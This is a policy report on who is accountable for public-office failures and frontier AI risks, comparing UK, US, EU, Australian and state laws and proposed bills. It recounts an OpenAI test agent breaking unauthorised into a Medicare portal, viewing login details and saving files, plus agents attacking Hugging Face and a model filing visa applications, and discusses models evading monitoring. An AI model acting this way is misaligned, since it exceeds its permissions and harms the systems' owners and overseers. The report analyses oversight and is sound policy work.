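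Clause 14 covers a breach of a duty to prevent death or serious injury, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), prosecutors would have to prove that:

- the official's post itself places her under a duty to prevent such harm, which is a question for the judge;
- she knew or ought to have known about that duty;
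- she intentionally or recklessly caused the harm, or a significant risk of it;
- her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect in the circumstances.

An official can commit this crime by failing to act, even if nobody is killed or injured. Recklessness means that the official was aware of the risk and that taking it was unreasonable, so an official who never noticed the danger would not be guilty. A reasonable excuse would also be a defence.

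The first requirement leaves out most unclaimed risks. The Ministry of Justice has in mind people such as firefighters, soldiers and police officers, on whom others rely for protection. An inspector with a legal duty to keep a dam safe might commit the offence if she ignored readings she knew showed danger. A civil servant who saw the same readings while working on farm subsidies would not, because his post gives him no duty to protect anyone from dams. If nobody had the job of inspecting the dam, there might be nobody to prosecute.

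Clause 13 has attracted less attention but bears more directly on blame avoidance. It would make it an offence for an official to use her position to gain a benefit or cause a detriment if she knows or ought to know that this is seriously improper. "Using" a power includes failing to use it, and protecting someone's reputation counts as a benefit. A director who had the power to close a dangerous clinic but deliberately left it open to avoid embarrassing her department could therefore face up to ten years in prison. The Ministry of Justice does not expect the offence to cover routine decisions, including those that carry out a political mandate, unless they are seriously improper.

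The Bill would also require officials and public bodies to come forward when they know something relevant to an inquiry, and to help it even if this makes them look bad. An authority or official who misled the public in a seriously improper way could commit a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of two years. According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, some private companies, including direct contractors of public bodies, would also have to be candid with inquiries. In a Lords debate printed in Westminster Brief's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, one peer objected that members of both Houses had excluded themselves from one of the clauses.

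The Public Office (Accountability) Bill is not yet law. MPs approved it in July 2026 after a delay over how it should apply to the intelligence services (Markson, 2026, *Duty of candour*), and it was still in the House of Lords on 26 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*).

Victims can already sue an official for misfeasance in public office, and the Bill would not change that. Such claims are very hard to win because victims must show that the official acted in bad faith. The liquidators of BCCI, a bank that collapsed in 1991, spent more than a decade suing the Bank of England over its supervision and abandoned the case in 2005, nearly two years into the trial.

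### Does liability make regulators defensive?

The usual objection is that officials who fear lawsuits will protect themselves at the public's expense. In *Stovin v Wise*, Hoffmann worried that councils would spend too much on improving roads and too little on schools and social services. He also thought it a reasonable guess, though he cited no study, that earlier rulings against councils had led building inspectors to insist on stronger foundations than houses needed.

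There is little evidence that liability makes public bodies over-cautious in general. In 1997 the Court of Appeal held a fire brigade liable after an officer switched off a building's sprinklers and made a fire worse. *Caparo Under Fire* (Hartshorne, Smith and Everton, 2000) examined the effects on the fire service and found little sign that fear of negligence claims had changed how brigades worked. Fire crews may be unusual, since they have little time to think about legal risk during a fire. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed in 2008 to change the rules on when public bodies must pay compensation. It dropped the idea in 2010 after the government opposed it, and complained that there was too little information about how much public bodies were already paying.

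There is better evidence that liability leads to narrower mandates. In 1979 Germany's highest civil court ruled that bank supervisors owed duties to individual depositors and could be liable to them. The German parliament responded in 1984 with the law that later defeated Peter Paul's claim. It declared that supervisors acted only in the public interest. The supervisors kept the same work and powers, but depositors lost their right to compensation for negligence.

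Agencies can also narrow their own commitments. In the Utah wilderness case, campaigners argued that the Bureau of Land Management had promised in its land use plan to monitor off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the promise, partly because it expected that doing so would lead the bureau to write much vaguer plans. That prediction is plausible, and vaguer plans would make the bureau less answerable to everyone else who reads them.

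Personal liability seems most likely to scare people away. In October 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for giving false reassurance before an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila. The head of the national commission on major risks, who was not a defendant, resigned the next day, as did other members. An appeal court later cleared all six scientists. The prosecutors' complaint was serious, because some residents had stayed indoors as a result of what they were told, but for a while fewer people were willing to advise Italy about disasters.

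Clause 14 of the British Bill reduces this danger by excluding honest mistakes and requiring a prosecutor's consent. But it applies only to people who have a duty to protect others, so it gives officials a new reason to decline responsibility for a poorly understood risk. A hammer provision doesn't have this effect, because the penalty falls on the industry and no official has to go to court.

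## Who is responsible for frontier AI risks now?

In December 2026, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Australia all had officials working on frontier AI risks, but none of their arrangements passed all five tests of ownership. An incident in Australia shows where the arrangements were weakest.

### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model as an agent. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much public money was spent on medicines for skin diseases in parts of the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it took steps that nobody had authorised. On 18 June it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It ran commands there,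 looked at internal files and login details, and saved files of its own. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records.

Two organisations could have prevented this. OpenAI controlled the agent, but Australia had no law specifically about keeping AI agents under control. Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, was responsible for securing its own portal. In 2024 the national auditor had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

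The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, advises organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks from malicious people using AI against the organisation and from the organisation's own use of AI. OpenAI's agent fell into neither category, so an executive who took the job description literally could have left out the risk of somebody else's AI breaking in by accident.

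Nobody noticed the breach until August, when OpenAI found it while reviewing its training after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It had no deadline to meet. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Parliament that notification was at their discretion. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

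The email then took a few days to get from the agency to the national cyber security centre. Officials next briefed a minister, and only then the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney, where Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said that the company had wanted to understand the facts before it contacted anyone, and that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical people. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he describes OpenAI as trying to invent "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". A company in that position has to decide how quickly to report itself, to whom, and in how much detail,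 and each choice affects how bad it looks.

OpenAI had confirmed that its agents reached data on at least five federal and state government websites. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government was therefore relying on OpenAI alone to detect and report what its agents had done.

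The committee could question the company in public, which makes it a forum in Bovens's sense, but it could not impose a penalty for what happened in June. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the agent broke no current law. No court has tested that second claim, and at the time of the hearing the government was still considering whether the breach was illegal.

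Embarrassment changed OpenAI's behaviour. It has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it said it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. When it found another breach, in New South Wales, it told the state government within 48 hours. It is less clear that a company would do the same if no parliament were asking questions.

The prime minister's department reviewed the incident with several other bodies, including Services Australia, the agency that had failed to notice the breach. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Albanese promised compulsory reporting and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. But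 the recommendation is only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting. It creates no duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes.

The government will also consider making it a crime to develop a model that does harm if the developer failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. British employers have a similar general duty, and they must prove that their measures were reasonable. The effect of the Australian law would depend heavily on whether developers had to do the same. Until Australia makes reporting mandatory, a developer whose agent does the same thing again can still decide whether to tell anyone.

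### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the US government's work on AI. "Super intelligence" is now his administration's official term for AI of any kind. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Its three vice-chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The vice-president and the defence secretary are members, according to Hindustan Times.

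The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to the president on how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) calls the questions it must answer "extremely thorny". The report is due around 12 February 2027 and must cover cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of regulating too much. The Force has also asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

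Politico obtained a copy of the charter for Trump's superintelligence task force. According to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, the charter makes AI labs ultimately responsible for the risks that their models amplify, while the federal government's role is to understand the changes and enforce the country's laws. The charter doesn't bind any lab. When the Robens committee gave much the same answer about employers, Parliament followed it with a statute, inspectors and criminal penalties.

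The Force has not disclosed any regulatory powers of its own. It is supposed to recommend better ways of responding to incidents under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its members have powers through their ordinary jobs. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can sue a company that deceives its customers. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody yet knew what authority the new role would have, or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models.

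The first case came quickly, when Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public website in August and another in May. The department did not process any of them. The Force's leaders then warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, the vice-chair from the Pentagon, is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks.

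The Force calls such reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. However, UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how anyone would check that companies comply or what would happen if they didn't. The charter reportedly leaves open whether labs should have a legal duty to report. A lab that hid an incident would risk the president's anger, which may strongly deter companies that want government contracts and favourable rules. But his anger is harder to predict than a fine, and his successor may not share it.

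Clayton has mentioned the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risks. Both are permanent and get their powers from Congress. The Force expires after 120 days unless Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, extends it or moves its functions to another agency. If she does neither, no one will have the task of following up the February report.

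It also has the same conflict of interest as the Minerals Management Service, because Trump gave it the job of keeping America the world leader in AI.

### The accord, the prosecutors and the testers

Five days before Trump announced the Force, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company will have internal controls to watch its models during training and use, a team that makes sure the controls work, outside audits and board oversight. The companies also promised to work to stop their tools from accessing technical systems "in unintended ways" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*), which is what happened in the Medicare breach.

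The layers resemble the division of responsibilities in the EU's code of practice, and the outside audits would go further than most companies' own frameworks. But Trump calls the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. A company that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would face no set consequence, and a developer that didn't sign has promised nothing. One of the Force's vice-chairs, Scott Kupor, has suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials remained able to verify the results and pursue enforcement. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he points to existing product liability law as part of the answer. That would let some victims claim compensation, but only after the harm and only if they found out whose model had caused it.

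The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it created in a 13 October memo and announced on 5 November. According to National Law Review, it organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends which offences to pursue, and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It is the only one of these federal bodies whose main work is enforcing the law.

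Its remit is the misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. That clearly covers a foreign spy who steals a model, but it may not cover an American company whose agent gets into a hospital's computers during a test if nobody intended it to happen. The prosecutors could therefore plausibly be responsible for part of the risk of misuse, but not for loss of control.

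The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, is closer to an expert owner. It evaluates advanced models and develops voluntary standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the commerce secretary renamed it in 2025. It still had no formal authorisation from Congress in June 2026, when lawmakers published a draft bill that would have made it permanent and given it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft has not become law. Trump also asked for early access to new models that June, but labs take part voluntarily, and the center can warn a company that its model is dangerous but can't require it to delay the release.

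### Committees protect their ground

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many want to investigate AI companies. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, which would at least have given the Force a single committee to answer to. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions.

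The committee leaders want to work on AI, so this case doesn't quite fit Buzbee's regulatory commons. But each wants to keep the part in their committee's existing jurisdiction, so it's still possible that nobody will look at the whole. If one company's agents got into a bank, a hospital and a visa office in the same week, three or more committees could hold hearings, and each could reasonably leave it to the others to ask why the agents escaped.

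The leaders have a respectable case, since existing committees have experienced staff and can write laws, while a select panel might only be able to hold hearings. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. But a caucus is an informal group and can't compel a company to hand over documents.

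### State laws make developers report

Some American states have placed legal duties on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Such risks include a model evading its developer's control.

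Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act also covers models that a company uses only internally, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use.

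On paper, California's law does well on the first and last of the five tests, because it names the developer and attaches a penalty. It does less well on scope, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could probably have argued that the Medicare breach met neither condition. The penalty is also small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. And since each company writes its own framework, it can make violations less likely by promising less.

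New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise these developers on an ongoing basis, whereas California has no such body. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier AI law aimed at developers.

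Congress could still remove some of these duties. The draft bill from June would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, but not from regulating models already in use. It would instead have required developers to report serious incidents to the federal government.

### What the European AI Office can do

The EU's AI Act comes closest to passing the five tests. The developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test it, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, keep it secure, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

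The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to its source code. If the Commission has serious and well-founded concerns about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

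These powers give the AI Office real authority over the developers who create the risk. The Office also faces some outside checks, since a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangers it has missed and companies can challenge its fines in court. Developers are responsible for the risk, and the Office is accountable for supervising it. But the powers were only four months old in December, so there is little evidence of how the Office will use them.

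The Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, under which companies have five days to make a first report of a serious cyber security breach. If the agent had broken into a health portal in Lisbon, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report this because the model was unreleased, or because reading some statistics was not serious. The AI Office could have disputed this, because companies that sign the code agree to consider risks throughout a model's life, including its development. The AI Office would still have been in a better position than the Australian government, which had no rule to invoke.

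### Britain has testers without powers

Britain's science and technology department has been responsible for AI policy and keeps the register of AI risks. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release, and publishes some of its findings.

The institute has expertise but no statutory basis. Neither it nor the department can require a company to provide a model, delay a release, report an incident or fix a fault. Companies give the institute access because they want its help or its approval. Other regulators have firmer powers over the use of AI in their own fields, such as finance, but no British law makes a developer responsible for the risks of a frontier model as such. The Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers hacking, is an awkward substitute because prosecutors must show that the accused knew the access was unauthorised. That is difficult if the company only learned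 of the access two months later.

The institute's planned move to the Cabinet Office, which chooses the lead departments, might help, but it could also split the work. If the risk register stays with the science department, the officials who record the risk of loss of control will answer to a different minister from the scientists who test for it. Parliament has not given the people who know most about frontier AI risks the power to manage those risks, or said what should happen to these people if they fail.

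### No international body has the job

In September, Albanese described the Medicare breach to the United Nations General Assembly, but no UN body was responsible for dealing with it. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel summarises evidence but doesn't recommend particular policies, and the dialogue lets governments compare approaches. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects voluntary reports from companies on how they manage risks, and a network of national AI institutes works on testing methods.

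These bodies spread knowledge. Governments haven't asked any of them to inspect a developer, order a model's withdrawal or coordinate the response to an escaped agent. Governments also haven't agreed on a simple way to pass on a warning, such as the focal points that countries have for disease outbreaks. OpenAI sent a warning for Australia to a general inbox.

### Risks and their present owners

The table lists the main risks and who, if anyone, must manage each one in December 2026. "Partial gap" means that at least one of the jurisdictions described here has an owner for the risk, backed by legal powers, and "gap" means that none clearly does.

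| Risk | Who must manage it now | Who can make them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model helps someone to build a biological weapon or attack computers | Developers, under EU and state law | EU AI Office. State attorneys general can enforce a company's own framework. US prosecutors can pursue the attacker. | Partial gap: neither US federal law nor British law specifically requires a frontier developer to have safeguards |
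| A released model acts outside its operators' control | Developers, under EU and state law | EU AI Office and state attorneys general | Partial gap: California's reporting duty mostly begins once somebody is hurt |
| An unreleased model breaks into another organisation's computers | Developers, by voluntary promise. California covers internal use if the risk is catastrophic. | Nobody clearly, if the harm is small and unintended | Gap |
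| The victim of an AI agent doesn't know about the breach | Developers, at their own discretion | Nobody clearly. EU and state reports go to officials, who may be in a different country from the victim. | Gap |
| One AI system disrupts banks, hospitals and telephones together | Each sector's lead agency, for its own sector | Each agency, within its existing powers | Gap: no agency has the job of stopping the system |
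| Several companies' agents cause harm together, though each behaves acceptably alone | Nobody | Nobody | Gap |
| A new kind of danger that no list includes | Companies that signed the EU code must look for one. The Super Intelligence Force is reviewing AI risks until February. | EU AI Office | Partial gap |

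## Which designs could give frontier AI risks an owner?

Safety duties, named managers, lead agencies and liability could each fill some of these gaps. Which one suits a particular risk depends mostly on who can stop the harm and whether anyone else would notice it in time.

### Nine designs and four risks

An AI agent may act without authority in someone else's systems, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia's Medicare portal. Someone may misuse a released model, for example to plan a cyber attack. A developer may lose control of a model before release, perhaps because the model disables monitoring of its training.

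The hardest risk to assign is harm that many developers' systems cause only in combination. Suppose hospitals use AI purchasing agents from five developers, and a rumour spreads that an antibiotic is running short. Each agent orders an extra month's supply, as a careful human buyer might. Together, these orders empty the warehouses and create a real shortage.

In the table, "strong" means the design would give someone both the duty and the practical ability to prevent or stop the harm. "Partial" means it would help, with an important limit, and "weak" means it would do little. These ratings are judgements, because nobody has yet tried most of the designs on frontier AI.

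| Design | Agent in someone else's systems | Misuse of a released model | Loss of control before release | Harm from many developers' systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety duty on developers | Strong: the developer runs the test and can isolate it | Partial: the developer controls the safeguards but not the user | Partial: the duty applies from the first day, but nobody knows which precautions are enough | Weak: each developer can show that its own system behaved acceptably |
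| Safety case that a regulator must accept | Partial: a regulator can reject a bad test plan but can't approve every test | Strong: experts can challenge the safeguards before anybody has the model | Partial: it helps only if the developer must submit it before training | Weak: each case covers one developer |
| Named senior manager | Partial: she can stop a test, but she may live abroad | Partial: she answers for the safeguards, but misuse may come after she has left | Partial: she can halt the work, but outsiders may never learn whether she did | Weak: her responsibilities end with her company |
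| Lead agency with legal powers | Partial: it can warn victims but can't watch every test | Strong, unless the developer has let people download the model | Partial: it needs a right to examine unreleased models | Partial: it can look at several developers together, if its mandate says so |
| Duty to assess national risks | Weak: it can identify the danger but not stop a test | Weak: nobody has to act on the assessment | Weak: officials can't see inside the company | Partial: it can combine evidence from many sectors |
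| Company risk register | Partial: a good entry shows who can stop the test | Partial: it shows who looks after each safeguard | Partial: it helps only if outsiders read it | Weak: each register covers one company |
| Liability channelled to the developer | Partial: victims can claim only if they learn of the breach | Partial: the damage may exceed what the company can pay | Weak: there may be no victim until it is too late | Weak: there is no single developer to sue |
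| Automatic ban if a regulator misses a deadline | Partial: it forces officials to write rules, which may be poor | Partial: it can't recall models that people have already downloaded | Partial: somebody must be able to detect secret training | Weak: legislators have to know which rule to demand |
| State's duty to protect life | Weak: most break-ins threaten nobody's life | Partial: the authorities must have known of the danger | Partial: the danger is hard to prove in advance | Partial: the state can't blame another department, but judges act slowly |

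Most of these designs deal with one company at a time, so they would not prevent the antibiotic shortage. A lead agency could do better by limiting emergency orders from every purchasing agent, much as Britain's Financial Policy Committee got regulators to limit every lender's riskiest mortgages. But the agency would first need a mandate that covers how different companies' systems affect one another.

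### The Medicare breach under three designs

The breach of 18 June 2026 went unnoticed until August, and OpenAI reported it on 10 September. Three of the designs would have changed different parts of what happened.

If Australia had placed a general safety duty on AI developers, OpenAI would have had to do whatever was reasonably practicable, before the test began, to keep its agent out of other people's systems. It could, for example, have let the agent visit only approved websites, or had somebody check the records of each test within days. If the law had followed section 40 of Britain's 1974 Act, OpenAI would also have had to prove in court that it could not reasonably have done more. That would have been difficult, because OpenAI took about two months to find the breach in its own records.

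However, the duty would need new wording. Australia's work safety laws already follow the British model, but they protect people's health and safety, and an AI agent that reads files on a statistics portal does not injure anyone.

A general duty does not by itself make anyone report an incident either. Britain has separate regulations that require employers to report certain near misses within ten days of when they happen. Under that deadline, a report on the Medicare breach would have been due by 28 June, before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. A rule for AI would have to count the deadline from the day the developer discovers the incident. It would also have to require developers to check their records, because otherwise they could avoid the deadline by not reading them.

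Under a version of the British regime for banks, OpenAI would have had to make one executive responsible for agent tests before June. The executive would have had to take reasonable steps to ensure that engineers isolated the agents, somebody read the records, and staff knew whom outside the company to warn about a break-in.

Once OpenAI found the breach, the British conduct rules would have required the executive to tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know. The rules set no fixed deadline, but a delay of several weeks would have been hard to defend. Australia would also have needed a regulator to receive her report and some legal power over an executive who probably lives in California.

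Before June, a lead agency with powers could have set rules for developers whose agents visit Australian websites and published an emergency address monitored day and night. In August, OpenAI might have had 72 hours to report the breach, and the agency would have had to warn Services Australia the same day. The agency could then have ordered OpenAI to stop similar tests and search its records for other break-ins. It probably could not have prevented the breach, because it would not have known about a test on OpenAI's own computers.

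Australia could adopt more than one of these designs, because the safety duty does most to prevent a breach, while the agency does most to shorten the time before the victim learns of one.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed American proposal, H.R. 9925, combines several designs. Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts led the three Republican and three Democratic sponsors who introduced it in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), Roman Yampolskiy, an AI expert at the University of Louisville, called the bill a "positive step" because it acknowledges that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight.

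The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days, license the organisations that check them, and receive incident reports. An earlier draft, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), gave oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead.

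The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model before or at release. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework. Register with the Under Secretary. Hire an outside auditor every year. Normally report every three months on catastrophic risks from models used internally. |
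| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months. |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would have access to the company's records, staff and systems, including unreleased models in internal use. If it thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

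The bill defines safeguards as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is more lenient than British safety law, which excuses a company from a precaution only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a model could greatly speed up the search for new medicines but might also help someone make a dangerous virus. If a $2 million filter would remove most of that danger, the British test would almost certainly require it, but a verifier applying the bill's definition could pass the model without it.

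The 72 hours for reporting an incident begin when the developer has good reason to believe that one has happened. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is harmed, whereas California's law requires a death or an injury.

The bill doesn't define loss of control, but OpenAI would probably have had to report the Medicare breach to Washington within three days of finding it. The bill doesn't require the developer or the Under Secretary to warn the organisation whose computers the agent entered.

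A developer that broke the reporting or verification rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The US attorney general could bring the case, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports.

The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect at once and last for up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

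No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would be a change from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

### Does the bill pass the five tests?

The bill makes three officials responsible for the risks but divides the work among them. The Under Secretary would know most about the risks but could neither stop a model nor sue its developer. The commerce secretary could stop a model after consulting the Under Secretary, but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. The attorney general could sue. If a company reported a small loss of control every month, the Under Secretary could order extra assessments, but each official might expect another to stop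 the model or sue.

The scope leaves larger gaps. As in California's law, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. The Medicare breach was far too small for an emergency order. An antibiotic shortage that killed a few people at each of many hospitals might not be a single incident, and each developer could argue that its own agent had not materially contributed.

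The scope could also shrink. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even though developers tend to need less computing power over time to reach the same capability. A small company with a dangerous new model might therefore fall outside the bill.

The bill creates strong powers over developers but gives the new office no money except fees to cover the cost of registration. The June draft would at least have funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

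Outside checking is one of the bill's better features. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had checked proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had recommended sufficient corrections and the developer had ignored them. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But developers would choose their own verifiers, and victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

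Under the bill, a violation that lasted a year could cost a developer up to $365 million. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice, though the Under Secretary's rules might make some corrections compulsory. The commerce secretary would face no consequence for ignoring a verifier's warning of an imminent catastrophe and would not have to give a reason. Congress could improve this with a small change requiring the secretary either to act or to explain to its committees why not.

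The bill would also remove states as owners of some of these risks, by stopping them from imposing their own duties on developers about transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that this clause targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The clause has no start date, while developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal frameworks. If the clause took effect immediately, developers could go months without a state or federal requirement to have a framework.

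### The rewrite and the end of the Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing and that the House might vote in December. But Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, asked for new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

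The original FRONTIER Act bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it and the president signs it first. If it lapses, a member will have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the committees will have to start again.

Democrats will run those committees, but they will have only 56 of the 100 senators, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. President Trump could also veto a bill. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, these obstacles favour bipartisan proposals such as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's rewrite would let states keep their stronger laws, but it might lose the Republican votes the bill needs.

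Two other drafts may compete with it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have outlined a SAFE AI Act that includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could go further, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

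Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Its threshold for government action resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from an official who misused the power, but it would slow the response to an emergency somewhat. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

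### Single regulators and personal duties

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator could deal with a fault that affects banks and hospitals on the same day, which is not currently any British regulator's job. It would still need to draw on the knowledge of the bodies that already supervise banks and hospitals.

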